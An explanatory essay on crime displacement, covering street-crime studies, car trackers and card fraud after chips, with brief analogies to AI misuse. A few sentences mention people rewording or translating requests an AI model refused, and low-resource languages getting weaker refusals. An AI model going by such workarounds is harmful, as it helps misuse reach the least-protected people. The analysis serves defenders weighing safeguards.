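# Does uneven protection push misuse toward the least-defended targets?

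## What it means for harm to move, and how to tell whether it has

Banks, police forces, websites and AI companies protect what they control to different standards, and in some languages better than in others, and people who intend harm can often choose where to try. Criminologists call it displacement when a safeguard prevents harm at one target but causes it to reappear at another target, at another time or by another method. The idea began with street crime, but it applies equally to fraud, spam, online propaganda and the misuse of AI models. In each case, a defender who makes one target harder to attack needs to know how much of the harm has gone, how much has moved, and who suffers it now.

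Car theft is a simple example. In the early 1970s, under an agreement with the government, British manufacturers began fitting steering locks to new cars, but not to cars already on the road. As Webb recounts in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (1994), thieves then took far fewer new cars, while the risk to older cars without locks nearly doubled. A decade earlier, West Germany had required the locks on old cars as well as new ones within a year, which left thieves few cars without steering locks to turn to.

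### The kinds of displacement

A target here is anything an attacker can choose between: a victim, a place, a language, a platform, a payment channel or an AI model. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, riskier or less rewarding, including locks, monitoring, bans, identity checks and a model's refusals.

Thomas Reppetto brought the word "displacement" into criminology in a 1976 article and listed five forms of it. Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth, a change of perpetrator, in 1990. The street examples below largely follow Andresen's 2010 encyclopedia entry, *Displacement*, and the online ones are analogies.

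| What changes | On the street | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Burglars move to a neighbourhood with no watch scheme | A propaganda network moves to a platform with fewer moderators |
| Time | Offenders wait until the patrol ends | Spammers send at weekends, when fewer staff are watching |
| Target | Burglars pass the house with an alarm sign and enter the one next door | Fraudsters turn from one bank's customers to another's |
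| Method | Car thieves learn to defeat a new lock | A user rewords a request that an AI model refused |
| Type of offence | Car thieves take up armed robbery | Card thieves take up romance scams |
| Perpetrator | A newcomer takes the place of an arrested offender | A new group opens accounts after a ban removes the old one |

The boundaries of the concept are less clear than the table suggests. Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* (1995), points out that Reppetto never fully defined the term and that later researchers chose definitions to fit their data, so behaviour that one of them counts as displacement could be cited by another as proof that none occurred. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide for police, *Defining Displacement*, classes a change of perpetrator as "replacement", because it reserves "displacement" for changes that offenders make so that they can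 carry on. This distinction should matter to defenders, even if victims will not care much about it, because banning people achieves little if the opportunity keeps attracting successors.

The reason for the move also matters. A thief who changes targets because a better one has appeared is not responding to a safeguard. Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) call this "switching" in *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a report for the UK Home Office. Their example is the late 1990s, when mobile phone thefts rose sharply while thefts of car stereos and other goods fell. Thieves may have switched just because they noticed that phones had quickly become common.

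Harm can also decrease at targets that nobody protected. Clarke and Weisburd named this effect diffusion of benefits in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994) and traced it to two processes. In deterrence, offenders know that the risk of arrest has risen somewhere but not where. On a fleet of 80 buses in the north of England, two carried live cameras and three carried dummies. Local schoolchildren knew about the cameras but not which buses had them, and vandalism dropped across the whole fleet. In discouragement, the risk of arrest stays the same but the reward no longer seems worth the effort. Burglars on one British housing estate had been stealing cash from coin-fed gas and electricity meters. Once some homes had ordinary billed meters, burglars could no longer count on finding cash, and the risk of burglary fell for the other homes too.

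Both processes depend on what attackers believe, so they are presumably weaker where an attacker can test each target with little time or risk. An attacker can try the same request on several AI models in a few minutes. Finding out which of 80 buses has a camera takes longer, and a wrong guess may lead to arrest.

### The attacker's choice

Whether harm moves depends on what else is on offer. In the simplest model an attacker ranks targets by expected gain:

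*expected gain = value of success × chance of success − cost*

Cost includes money, time, effort and the risk of punishment. Doing nothing has an expected gain of zero, so an attacker who reasons this way won't choose a target with an expected gain below zero. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker faces three targets and a safeguard then cuts the chance of success at target A from 50 to 15 per cent.

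| Target | Value | Chance | Cost | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50%, then 15% | 20 | 30 | −5 |
| B | 80 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 90% | 20 | −2 | −2 |

The attacker moves from A to B, although nothing about B has changed. A milder safeguard could also have caused this move. If the attacker had a 35 per cent chance of success at A, the expected profit there would still be 15, but B would yield more. At 45 per cent, A would yield 25, which is more than B, so the attacker would stay. Weak protection attracts attackers only if they can gain enough to justify the effort. Target C has the weakest protection of the three, but it offers so little that nobody attacks it before or after the safeguard is added.

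To move, the attacker may have to learn a language, open new accounts or find new accomplices. If getting from A to B costs more than 20, giving up becomes the best option. A mobile attacker is one who is able and willing to switch. *Step 12*, another guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, concludes from this that offenders are most likely to turn to places, targets and methods similar to the ones they have lost, so a defender can predict displacement by looking for the easiest change.

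For attackers who work at scale, cost alone can determine whether a weakness is exploited. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, gives the example of a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. Any one such account looks easy to break into, but learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. The attack is therefore unprofitable, and most people with this weakness come to no harm. Anything that made the names cheaper to find, including automation, would change the calculation.

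An older view in criminology treats crime as hydraulic, so that suppressing it in one place produces the same amount elsewhere. Andresen, following the criminologist Steven Lab, sets out what this requires: offenders must need to commit a fixed amount of crime, be willing to change how they do it, respond rationally to risks and rewards, and have alternatives available. But people who respond to risks and rewards will stop once the risk is high enough or the reward low enough. Total displacement therefore requires an unusual attacker who is flexible about everything except how much to offend. The paid staff of an influence operation (a coordinated and deceptive effort to sway public opinion, often through fake accounts) might come close if they have a quota to fill, but a teenager who stole a car because it was unlocked probably does not.

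Defenders can also remove a choke point, which is a resource that attackers need for several targets and cannot easily replace, such as a bank willing to process payments for counterfeit goods. This makes misuse harder in every row of the table at once and leaves attackers fewer alternatives to move to.

Some rows, however, are outside anyone's control. With a hosted model, which people use through its developer's own service, the developer can monitor use and ban accounts. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run privately and modify, so its developer can't monitor use or ban users after release. An attacker can therefore always gain at least as much as an open-weight model offers, however good the safeguards on hosted models become.

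### Moved, always there, or new

A lot of misuse at a badly protected target does not show that the misuse came from anywhere else. Imagine an AI model that reliably refuses harmful requests in English but often answers them in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training AI systems. If misuse in that language is high, there are at least three possible reasons:

- The model may always have given its speakers harmful answers more often. That is a standing difference in protection.
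- English speakers may have begun translating their requests after the developer tightened the English safeguards. That is displacement.
- People who would not have looked for such help anywhere may have tried it because it was easy. That is induced misuse: misuse that would not have happened at all without an easy, weakly protected opportunity.

The reasons can overlap, but only displacement counts against the English safeguards, because the other two kinds of misuse would have reached the weak spot even without them. Induced misuse is in one respect the most hopeful of the three, because closing the weak spot ends it completely.

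People easily mistake harm that was already there for harm that has moved. In the mid-1980s, police in Newport News, Virginia, shut down a street-corner marijuana market, and some officials said the dealers had merely moved to a nearby corner. *Step 12* reports that other officers looked more closely and found that the dealers there sold heroin, that none had come from the marijuana market, and that their trade was older than the one the police had closed. Complaints about the marijuana had led the police to notice the heroin market.

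Induced harm is easiest to recognise when an opportunity disappears. Motorcycle thefts fell after Germany introduced helmet laws for motorcyclists. Clarke and Weisburd note that theft did not shift substantially to cars or bicycles, and suggest that neither offered the same thrill. If that is right, many of those thefts would not have happened without the opportunity to steal a motorcycle.

### What the counts have to show

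Comparing rates of harm at the two targets over the same period, adjusted for how many people use each, is enough to establish a standing difference. Showing displacement also requires counts from before and after the safeguard, at protected and unprotected targets, and a comparison group of similar targets that share the general trend but aren't affected by the safeguard. Showing induced misuse requires the total across all plausible alternatives. That total should rise when the easy opportunity opens, by more than the general trend would explain and with no matching fall elsewhere.

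The comparison group is the part people most often leave out. In the British steering-lock case, vehicle thefts as a whole rose by 42 per cent between 1969 and 1973, so some of the added risk to older cars might have come even without the locks. Conversely, Morgan and colleagues warn that people can easily mistake a falling trend for diffusion of benefits.

The displacement rate is the increase in incidents elsewhere divided by the decrease at the protected target, and ignoring the background trend can distort it. Suppose, in an invented example, that incidents at a protected site fall from 400 to 260, while incidents at an unprotected site rise from 200 to 220. The raw counts give a displacement rate of 14 per cent (20 divided by 140). But if incidents in the comparison group fell by 10 per cent over the same period, the protected site would have had 360 incidents without the safeguard,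 and the unprotected site 180. The safeguard therefore reduced incidents by 100 at the protected site and added 40 at the unprotected one, so the true rate is 40 per cent.

A badly chosen comparison group can be as misleading as having none. Clarke and Weisburd worried about groups so close to the safeguard that they share in its benefits. If this diffusion had made incidents in the example's comparison group fall by 20 per cent instead of 10, the same calculation would give 60 incidents prevented and 60 displaced. The safeguard would appear to have no net benefit, even though it had reduced incidents beyond its intended target.

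Even with a sound comparison, displaced harm can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Andresen describes nine neighbourhoods in a square. The middle one has ten crimes in a given period, and the other eight average five each. A prevention scheme halves crime in the middle, and five of the surrounding neighbourhoods each gain one of the missing crimes. Displacement is total, but each affected neighbourhood has gone only from five crimes to six, and a count that averages five commonly varies by two or so through chance. Adding up all eight neighbours doesn't solve the problem, because a rise from 40 to 45 is still within the usual range. Pease made the same point about burglars who spread out into robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing, where "even total displacement would be undetectable".

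So a finding of no displacement often means only that none was detected, and this applies to the motorcycle thefts too. Records that follow the same people or accounts from one target to another are better evidence than totals, because they can reveal a move too small to show up in the counts. But they don't establish why someone moved. Someone who turns up on a second platform a week after a ban has probably moved because of it, but may have had an account there for years.

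### The arithmetic of net harm

When the counts are good and the displacement rate is known, the simplest calculation, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing uses, is to subtract the increase in crime elsewhere from the reduction in the target area. If there are 100 fewer crimes in the target area and 50 more elsewhere, the net reduction is 50. This treats every incident as equally bad. Barr and Pease had already distinguished benign displacement, where the new pattern of crime does less damage than the old, from malign displacement, where it does more. Morgan and colleagues give an example of malign displacement. When electronic immobilisers stopped thieves from starting cars without a key, some of those who kept stealing cars turned to burglary and robbery to get the keys.

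Relative harm, meaning the harm of a displaced incident divided by the harm of one at the protected target, brings this into the sum:

*net gain = incidents prevented × (1 − displacement rate × relative harm)*

If a safeguard prevents 100 incidents, but 40 reappear elsewhere and each does twice the harm there, the net gain is 100 − (40 × 2), equivalent to preventing 20 of the original incidents. Counting only incidents at the protected target would give a gain of 100, and subtracting the displaced incidents without weighting them by harm would give 60. The gain disappears when the displacement rate times the relative harm reaches 1, such as when half the incidents move and each does twice the harm, or when 40 per cent move and each does two and a half times the harm. Diffusion of benefits, in which a safeguard also prevents incidents at unprotected targets, counts as a negative displacement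 rate. If the safeguard prevents ten equally harmful incidents at those targets and displaces none, the gain is 110.

The displacement rate can, at least in principle, be found by counting. Relative harm also takes judgement, because it means weighing a stolen car against a robbery, or a bank's loss against the same loss to a pensioner. The total also doesn't show who is harmed. In the example with a net gain of 20, people at the unprotected targets suffer new harm equal to 80 of the original incidents, and they may have had no say in the safeguard that displaced it. Barr and Pease saw that displacement could occasionally make things fairer, if it spreads crime more evenly instead of leaving it with a few repeat victims. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing classes a shift towards more vulnerable groups as malign, even if the number of crimes stays the same.

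## Street crime: how often prevention moves offences elsewhere

Criminologists have looked for displacement after well over a hundred attempts to prevent street crime, and most of their findings contradict the hydraulic view, which holds that preventing crime in one place just moves it to another. When a scheme works, crime nearby is at least as likely to fall as to rise, and any rise is usually smaller than the number of crimes prevented. The main weakness of this evidence is that researchers have mostly looked in the next few streets. Some studies that looked further away or had more statistical power found signs of more displacement.

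### What the reviews found

The best-known count comes from Guerette and Bowers (2009), *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, which reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. This approach changes the setting of a crime, for instance with locks, lighting or cameras, rather than the people who commit it. One evaluation could look for several kinds of displacement, so the 102 yielded 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of them and diffusion of benefits in 27 per cent.

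These percentages describe how often researchers saw signs of movement, not how much crime moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" either effect, so a rise of five burglaries could count as much as a rise of five hundred. Nearly half the observations showed neither effect, and some of those schemes were probably too small to produce a detectable change nearby. Only 13 evaluations had the data Guerette and Bowers needed to estimate the size of the effect, and in those, any displacement was partial.

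The count also depends on what researchers examined. They usually looked at whether crime moved to another place, and found displacement in 23 per cent of those observations. Only 5 per cent of observations concerned a change of time, but 36 per cent of these showed displacement. Another 14 per cent concerned a change of target, and 33 per cent of these showed it. Researchers may have checked for changes of time or target mainly where they already suspected them, so the higher figures might not hold generally. Still, the kinds of displacement that matter most online are among those criminologists have studied least.

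Reviews of policing have reached similar conclusions. In *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011), Bowers, Johnson and colleagues identified 44 eligible studies of patrols, crackdowns and similar work in particular places. For the 16 with enough data, they compared changes in crime in the policed area and the surrounding streets with changes in a control area. Crime fell significantly in the policed areas. The change in the surrounding streets was not statistically significant, and the benefits seemed at least as likely to spread to those streets as crime was to move there. This spread of benefits was most likely where officers had tried to address the causes of a local problem instead of only adding patrols.

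*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 43 studies of crime prevention in areas larger than a hot spot and combined the results of 20. None of the 43 was a randomised experiment. Crime fell significantly on average, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall. An offender who moves a few streets often stays inside a larger area, so their offences still count towards its total. A fall in that total is therefore some evidence that short moves did not cancel out the benefit. However, the reviews of policing and situational prevention share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

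A later review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found displacement more often. It covered studies published up to March 2021, and 38 of the 69 that tried to measure displacement (55 per cent) found some form of it. Much of the difference from the earlier 26 per cent may come from the unit of counting, because a study that looks in several places counts as positive if it finds displacement in any of them. CREST also reports diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that tried to measure it, and concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement. That comparison is unreliable because researchers may be more inclined to measure diffusion once they have noticed it.

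Offenders can respond to new security by changing their methods instead of moving nearby. In one of CREST's cases, employees at the port of Rotterdam became involved in cocaine trafficking after new security measures there. They helped smugglers get past the checks or supplied information and access cards, which a count of crime in the surrounding streets would not have detected.

### Measuring how much crime moved

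Bowers and Shane Johnson devised the weighted displacement quotient in 2003 to measure how much crime moves. It compares crime in the target area that gets the safeguard, a surrounding buffer where displaced crime would most probably appear, and a control area that shows the background trend.

*quotient = change in (buffer ÷ control) ÷ change in (target ÷ control)*

An invented example shows how it works.

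| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Ratio to control before | Ratio to control after | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 200 | 120 | 0.200 | 0.133 | −0.067 |
| Buffer | 300 | 294 | 0.300 | 0.327 | +0.027 |
| Control | 1,000 | 900 | | | |

The quotient is 0.027 divided by −0.067, or −0.4. Crime in the buffer fell slightly, but it would have fallen to 270 if it had followed the control area, so the buffer had 24 more crimes than expected. The target had 60 fewer than expected, and 24 is 40 per cent of 60. The quotient is therefore the displacement rate, corrected for the trend and with the sign reversed. A quotient of −1 means the buffer gained as many crimes as the target lost. A quotient above zero means the benefits spread to the buffer. For example, if the buffer had ended with 252 crimes, the quotient would be +0.3.

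The quotient becomes unreliable when the safeguard has had little effect. If crime in the target area had fallen to 178, only two fewer than expected, the same 24 extra crimes in the buffer would give a quotient of −12. The quotient also depends on the size of the buffer, because crime that moves beyond a small buffer isn't counted, and a real increase can be hard to detect among the thousands of unrelated offences in a large one.

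### Two tests designed to find displacement

Most evaluators wanted to know whether a scheme worked and treated displacement as a side issue. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2006), in *Does crime just move around the corner?*, designed a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, to measure displacement directly. Police concentrated on two sites, one with a drug market and the other with street prostitution, and did not target the neighbouring streets. Observers made more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each to the sites and their surroundings, so the researchers' measure did not depend on victims calling the police. They found no sign that crime had simply moved to the neighbouring streets, and the benefits seemed to have spread there.

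Interviews with offenders helped explain why. Some were unwilling to work elsewhere because they believed other offenders controlled those areas. Women who sold sex near a London park had earlier told Roger Matthews that they stopped after a police crackdown because the obvious alternative location was too far away to be worth the trouble. Sellers in these markets need customers to know where to find them, so the markets may be harder to move than theft.

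A much larger experiment in Bogotá, described in *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019), gave less reassuring results. In 2016 the city let researchers randomly assign 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next, to receive extra police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. For eight months, police spent about 77 minutes a day more than the normal 92 on each of 756 segments. City contractors were to clear rubbish and repair lights on 201 segments, 75 of which also had the extra patrols. The police added no officers, but patrol time on other streets fell by only about a minute a day. The researchers also tracked reported crime on 77,848 other segments within 250 metres.

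They estimated that the two measures prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated segments, while crime across the city rose by about 800, or 2 per cent. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The data appear to rule out a fall of more than 2 to 3 per cent in the city's total crime. The journal version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), lowered that limit to 2 per cent.

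At face value, a net rise of 800 crimes after 100 were prevented means 900 extra crimes nearby, a displacement rate of 900 per cent. Preventing one crime seems unlikely to cause nine others, and the estimates are probably too imprecise to give a reliable rate. The number prevented is small and uncertain, and the rise nearby comes from multiplying a tiny estimated change per street by tens of thousands of streets. The Bogotá results are therefore good evidence against a large citywide benefit but weak evidence on how much crime moved.

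The evidence is stronger that property and violent crime responded differently. Property crime rose by an estimated 990 offences and violent crime fell by 177. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them is. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who meets police on one street still wants the money and can try another, while someone who avoids a fight tonight may have no reason to start one tomorrow. The mayor's office attributed 81 per cent of the city's homicides in 2015 to fights. Blattman and colleagues also cite two examples in which offenders still had a motive and moved elsewhere. In an experiment in India, drunk drivers took other routes to avoid police checkpoints, and research from Mexico found that drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities after a crackdown.

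Earlier studies may have missed movement of this kind. Blattman and colleagues calculate that the median study of hot-spot policing had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some counted crime only within a block or two. But their result doesn't overturn the reviews. Among nine of the larger and better-designed policing studies they list, six reported diffusion and three reported displacement.

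### Hidden and visible trackers

Whether criminals can see a safeguard also affects where crime goes. The clearest evidence comes from Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the operator switches the transmitter on remotely, and police can follow its signal to the car.

In the United States, nothing on a car showed whether it had Lojack, a tracking device. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, while other crimes did not change appreciably. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports one fewer theft a year for every three trackers in central cities. Theft also fell, though by less, in the rest of the state, where displacement would have raised it.

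A hidden tracker made a buyer's car easier to recover but no less likely to be stolen, because thieves could not tell which cars had one. Buyers and their insurers therefore received less than 10 per cent of the total benefit, and almost all the rest went to other car owners in the area. Ayres and Levitt conclude that car owners left to themselves will buy far too few hidden trackers. Visible protection has the opposite problem, because the buyer gets the full benefit of sending the thief to somebody else's car.

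In 2001 Ford began fitting selected new models with Lojack, a hidden tracking device, at no charge in four Mexican states, which included the Mexico City and Guadalajara areas. Its dealers advertised this, and unlike in the United States, thieves could work out which cars had the device from the model, age and state. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' theft records from 1999 to 2004 to measure the effect. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 per cent, or about 119 a year. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by 52 per cent, or about 22 a year, so 18 per cent of the prevented thefts reappeared there. In the nearest third of those states, the theft risk for these models rose by 156 per cent.

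Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase in thefts of other models, and suggests that the trade in stolen parts explains this. A dealer who needs parts for a Ford Windstar can get them from a Windstar in the next state but not from a different model in the same street. However, the estimates for other models are very imprecise. In states without Lojack, the central estimate is 42 extra thefts a year, with a standard error of 49. If it were correct, more than half the prevented thefts would have moved. In the Lojack states, the central estimate is a fall of 298, with a standard error of 236, which would mean that diffusion far outweighed displacement. The 18 per cent therefore measures only displacement to the same models in other states, and total displacement could be quite different.

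The attacker's choice described earlier explains why it matters whether thieves can see the protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief gains 30 on average from stealing an ordinary car and loses 50 on average from stealing a tracked one. A thief who can tell them apart takes only ordinary cars and still gains 30 each time. If one car in ten has a hidden tracker, the expected gain from stealing any car falls to 22 (0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 50), so the trackers also make the other nine cars less attractive to steal. If four cars in ten have one, the thief can expect a loss.

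The effect in the United States was stronger than this suggests. Gonzalez-Navarro cites Ayres and Levitt's estimate that trackers in only 2 per cent of cars reduced theft by 60 per cent. This may be partly because professional thieves take the same small risk repeatedly. If 2 per cent of stolen cars have trackers, a workshop that strips 100 of them for parts has an 87 per cent chance of receiving at least one tracked car, and a single signal can lead the police to the workshop. According to NBER, Lojack led to the break-up of 53 such workshops in Los Angeles alone.

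The two countries differ in more than the visibility of the trackers, and neither study was a randomised experiment. But the Mexican data also allow a comparison between years. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service, and only 60 per cent did. Thieves could not see who had paid. The reduction in theft risk was 51 per cent in the first year and still 44 per cent in the second, so owners who stopped paying were probably benefiting from those who continued. Gonzalez-Navarro notes another possibility, that thieves didn't know the service could lapse.

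Users see an AI model's refusal at once, so it resembles the advertised trackers in Mexico. Monitoring that leads to a ban or an investigation weeks later is closer to the American trackers, provided that users have something to lose and cannot tell which services monitor them.

### Distance and delay

The Mexican thefts moved between states, too far for a buffer of a few blocks to detect. For much street crime, it is still reasonable to look for displacement nearby. Offenders prefer places they know, and the criminologist John Eck has argued that displacement becomes less likely farther from an offender's usual haunts, because unfamiliar places take more effort and carry unknown risks. Many offenders don't look for another target at all. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43 per cent said they would look for another target if something prevented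 a burglary. Some took the setback as bad luck and gave up for the day.

Displacement can also take time. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield studied a scheme that put gates across the alleys behind houses, which burglars had used to reach back doors. Burglary fell substantially, but the burglars who continued gradually used front doors and other ways in more often. A short evaluation could have missed this change. Most evaluations of crime prevention follow offenders' behaviour only briefly, and few check whether a benefit lasts.

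For an online attacker, one website is as close as another, and an unfamiliar one may take only minutes to explore. Other obstacles to switching targets remain, but they have little to do with geography. Displacement rates from street crime therefore poorly predict displacement in fraud or AI misuse, especially where the attacker has a lasting financial motive like the thieves in Bogotá. Displacement is also harder to measure online, because the equivalent of a geographic buffer zone is every target to which an attacker could easily switch, and defenders may not know which targets those are until attacks on them increase.

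## Payment cards: fraud after the introduction of chips

Over more than two decades, banks in much of the world have replaced the magnetic stripe on payment cards with a chip, at least for payments in shops. Where they completed the change, counterfeiting fell sharply. Criminals with stolen card details could still use old machines that read the stripe, or buy things by phone and internet, and both kinds of fraud increased. It is harder to say how much of this fraud had shifted from chip-protected payments, because online shopping was growing quickly in the same years and would have brought more fraud anyway.

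### What a chip protects

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment. Criminals can copy the data, for instance with a reader hidden in the slot of a cash machine, and write it onto a blank card that a terminal can't tell from the original. A chip holds a secret key that never leaves it. For each payment, the chip uses the key to calculate a new code, which the bank can check. Someone who records the code can't reuse it, and can't make the next one without the key.

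A chip only helps prevent fraud if the terminal uses it. In phone and online payments, which the industry calls "card-not-present" payments, the customer gives the card number, the expiry date and perhaps the security code, and anyone who has stolen these details can do the same. Chip cards have also usually kept their magnetic stripe so that they work where there are no chip readers, and a copy of the stripe works there too.

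### Machines that still read the stripe

In Australia, some cash machines that did not yet read chips were on the same streets as machines that did. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, describes the country's change to EMV, the international chip standard. Card networks set deadlines in April 2013 and April 2014, after which a shop or card issuer that had not adopted chips had to pay for counterfeit fraud. Cash machines had until the end of 2016. Counterfeit fraud rose after the shops' deadlines, and King attributes the rise to the cash machines. In 2017, counterfeit fraud fell to its lowest level since the change to chips began.

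For European criminals, the remaining stripe readers were mostly abroad. By 2010, counterfeit fraud on British cards had fallen to £47.6 million, most of it in other countries. It then changed little until 2016 and 2017, when it fell to £24.2 million. The United States, a large market that had kept the stripe, had introduced its own liability deadline for shops in October 2015. By 2025 the British figure was £4.7 million, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks.

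The European Central Bank's *Seventh report on card fraud* found the same pattern across the Single Euro Payments Area, which includes the EU, Britain and several other countries. Counterfeit fraud on the area's cards at terminals outside it fell by 77.2 per cent between 2015 and 2019, as other countries adopted chips. Total fraud on the cards outside the area fell by 34.5 per cent, so criminals did not simply switch to online purchases from merchants in the same countries. Some may have looked for weak terminals within the area, where cross-border counterfeit fraud rose by 42.4 per cent in 2019, although counterfeiting as a whole was still well below its 2015 level.

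These falls are good evidence that old terminals allowed counterfeiting to continue, but they don't show that the fraud had moved from Europe. Criminals were using copied cards abroad before European shops had chip readers, and the ECB began collecting its figures only in 2007, several years after many European countries had started switching to chips. Some of the fraud abroad was therefore due to existing weaknesses in protection there, and the figures can't separate it from fraud that moved from Europe.

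### The growth of remote fraud

More of the fraud went to remote purchases. In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City briefing, Hayashi (2025) notes that the rate of remote fraud rose significantly in many countries during the 2000s, immediately after they introduced chips. She attributes the rise to criminals changing targets.

In Britain, remote fraud rose every year from 2012 to 2016. UK Finance's figures show what has happened since:

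| Year | Counterfeit cards, £ million | Remote purchases, £ million | Remote purchases, million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 36.9 | 432.3 | 1.44 |
| 2017 | 24.2 | 408.4 | 1.40 |
| 2018 | 16.3 | 506.4 | 2.05 |
| 2019 | 12.8 | 470.2 | 2.16 |
| 2020 | 8.7 | 452.6 | 2.42 |
| 2021 | 4.7 | 412.5 | 2.43 |
| 2022 | 4.7 | 395.7 | 2.22 |
| 2023 | 4.7 | 360.5 | 2.13 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 412.5 | 2.83 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 423.5 | 3.20 |

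Australia's figures look even more like displacement. Remote fraud there rose steadily in 2012 and 2013, then sharply in 2014 after the liability deadlines. It was still growing by more than 13 per cent in 2017, when it reached A$476 million, or 85 per cent of all card fraud. Total card fraud rose from A$204 million in 2010 to A$561 million in 2017.

But the British figures don't fit a simple shift from counterfeiting to remote-purchase fraud. Between 2010 and 2017, counterfeit fraud fell by £23 million while total card fraud rose by £201 million, mostly through remote purchases. Even if the whole £23 million had moved online, it would explain only a small part of that increase. Chips may have prevented more than £23 million of counterfeit fraud, since it might have grown without them, but nobody knows how much more.

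Evidence from France gives a stronger reason for doubt. All French banks were issuing chip cards by 1994, yet the country's card fraud rate rose steadily from 2010 to 2015, and King found that total losses closely followed remote fraud. By then, French criminals had been dealing with chips in shops for more than 15 years. The more recent change was that people were buying more online.

### Dividing fraud by spending

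A fraud rate, the value of fraud divided by the value of payments, accounts for growth in payments. In Hayashi's figures for American debit cards, remote payments on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. Merchants lost about 10 cents to fraud per $100 of remote payments in 2011 and 13.4 cents in 2021. If these rates applied to all those payments, merchants' total losses rose almost sevenfold, from $360 million to $2.4 billion, while their losses per dollar rose by only a third.

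Correcting for growth in spending also changes the European picture. From 2015 to 2019, remote fraud on the area's cards rose by 15.9 per cent, or about €200 million, while fraud with physical cards fell by roughly €140 million. Without the correction, the rise in remote fraud more than offsets the fall in physical-card fraud, which would suggest that all of the prevented fraud had moved. But the ECB's totals imply that card spending grew by about 20 per cent in the same period, so remote fraud fell as a share of card spending. It probably fell further as a share of online spending, which grew faster.

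Hayashi used fraud rates to test whether the United States had the surge seen elsewhere, and found none on debit cards. On the same three networks, the remote fraud rate rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before chips could have had much effect. It then rose by less than 2 cents in the next two years and slightly more than 2 cents in the two after that. If chips had driven large numbers of criminals online, the rate should have risen faster after 2015.

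This counts against the idea that chips always cause a surge, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when chips work. Hayashi notes that fraud rates for debit cards used in person also rose on these networks after 2015. Criminals in the United States could still copy stripes, and many cards did not need a PIN, so criminals had less reason to switch to remote fraud. She also suggests that remote payments were better defended by then. When other countries adopted chips in the early 2000s, online sales may have been too small to justify spending much on security, whereas American banks and merchants already had a large online market to protect. If that explanation is right, protecting the likely alternative target first can reduce displacement.

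However, a steady fraud rate doesn't rule out displacement. Banks were getting better at detecting remote fraud, so the rate might have fallen without an influx of criminals. The total also still matters to a defender who wants to know how many people are being harmed, because a constant rate on five times as much spending means five times as much fraud.

### Two-step authentication in Europe

Europe later protected remote purchases too. Its rule on "strong customer authentication" requires customers to prove who they are in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. For a remote payment, the resulting code is valid only for that amount and payee, which gives online shopping protection similar to what the chip provides in a shop. The rule took effect in September 2019, but regulators allowed until the end of 2020 for online card payments to comply. It exempts some payments,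 such as small or apparently low-risk ones, and may not apply when the merchant's bank is outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

According to the European Banking Authority and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), card payments to recipients outside the EEA had 17 times the fraud rate of domestic payments in 2024. Within the EEA, card payments made without two-step authentication had twice the fraud rate of those made with it. The gap was wider in Cyprus in the first half of 2025, when fraud took 3.7 cents of every €100 paid by card without authentication and 1.1 cents of every €100 paid with it, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026).

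The rule alone does not explain the factor of 17, because payments outside the EEA had unusually high fraud rates even when customers authenticated them. The EBA and ECB mention poor cooperation between banks in different countries. The mix of payments probably matters too, since a domestic card payment is often a contactless payment in a supermarket. Such differences can even reverse the expected pattern. Bank transfers with two-step authentication have higher fraud rates than those without, because banks exempt many of the safest transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

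A high rate of fraud outside the EEA does not show that fraud moved there, either. Payments outside the Single Euro Payments Area accounted for 14 per cent of the value of card fraud in 2019, before the rule was fully in force, and payments outside the EEA accounted for 30 per cent in 2024. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 2019 figure counts Britain as inside the area and the 2024 figure counts it as outside. Without a series that keeps the same boundary, it is impossible to know how much of the increase is real.

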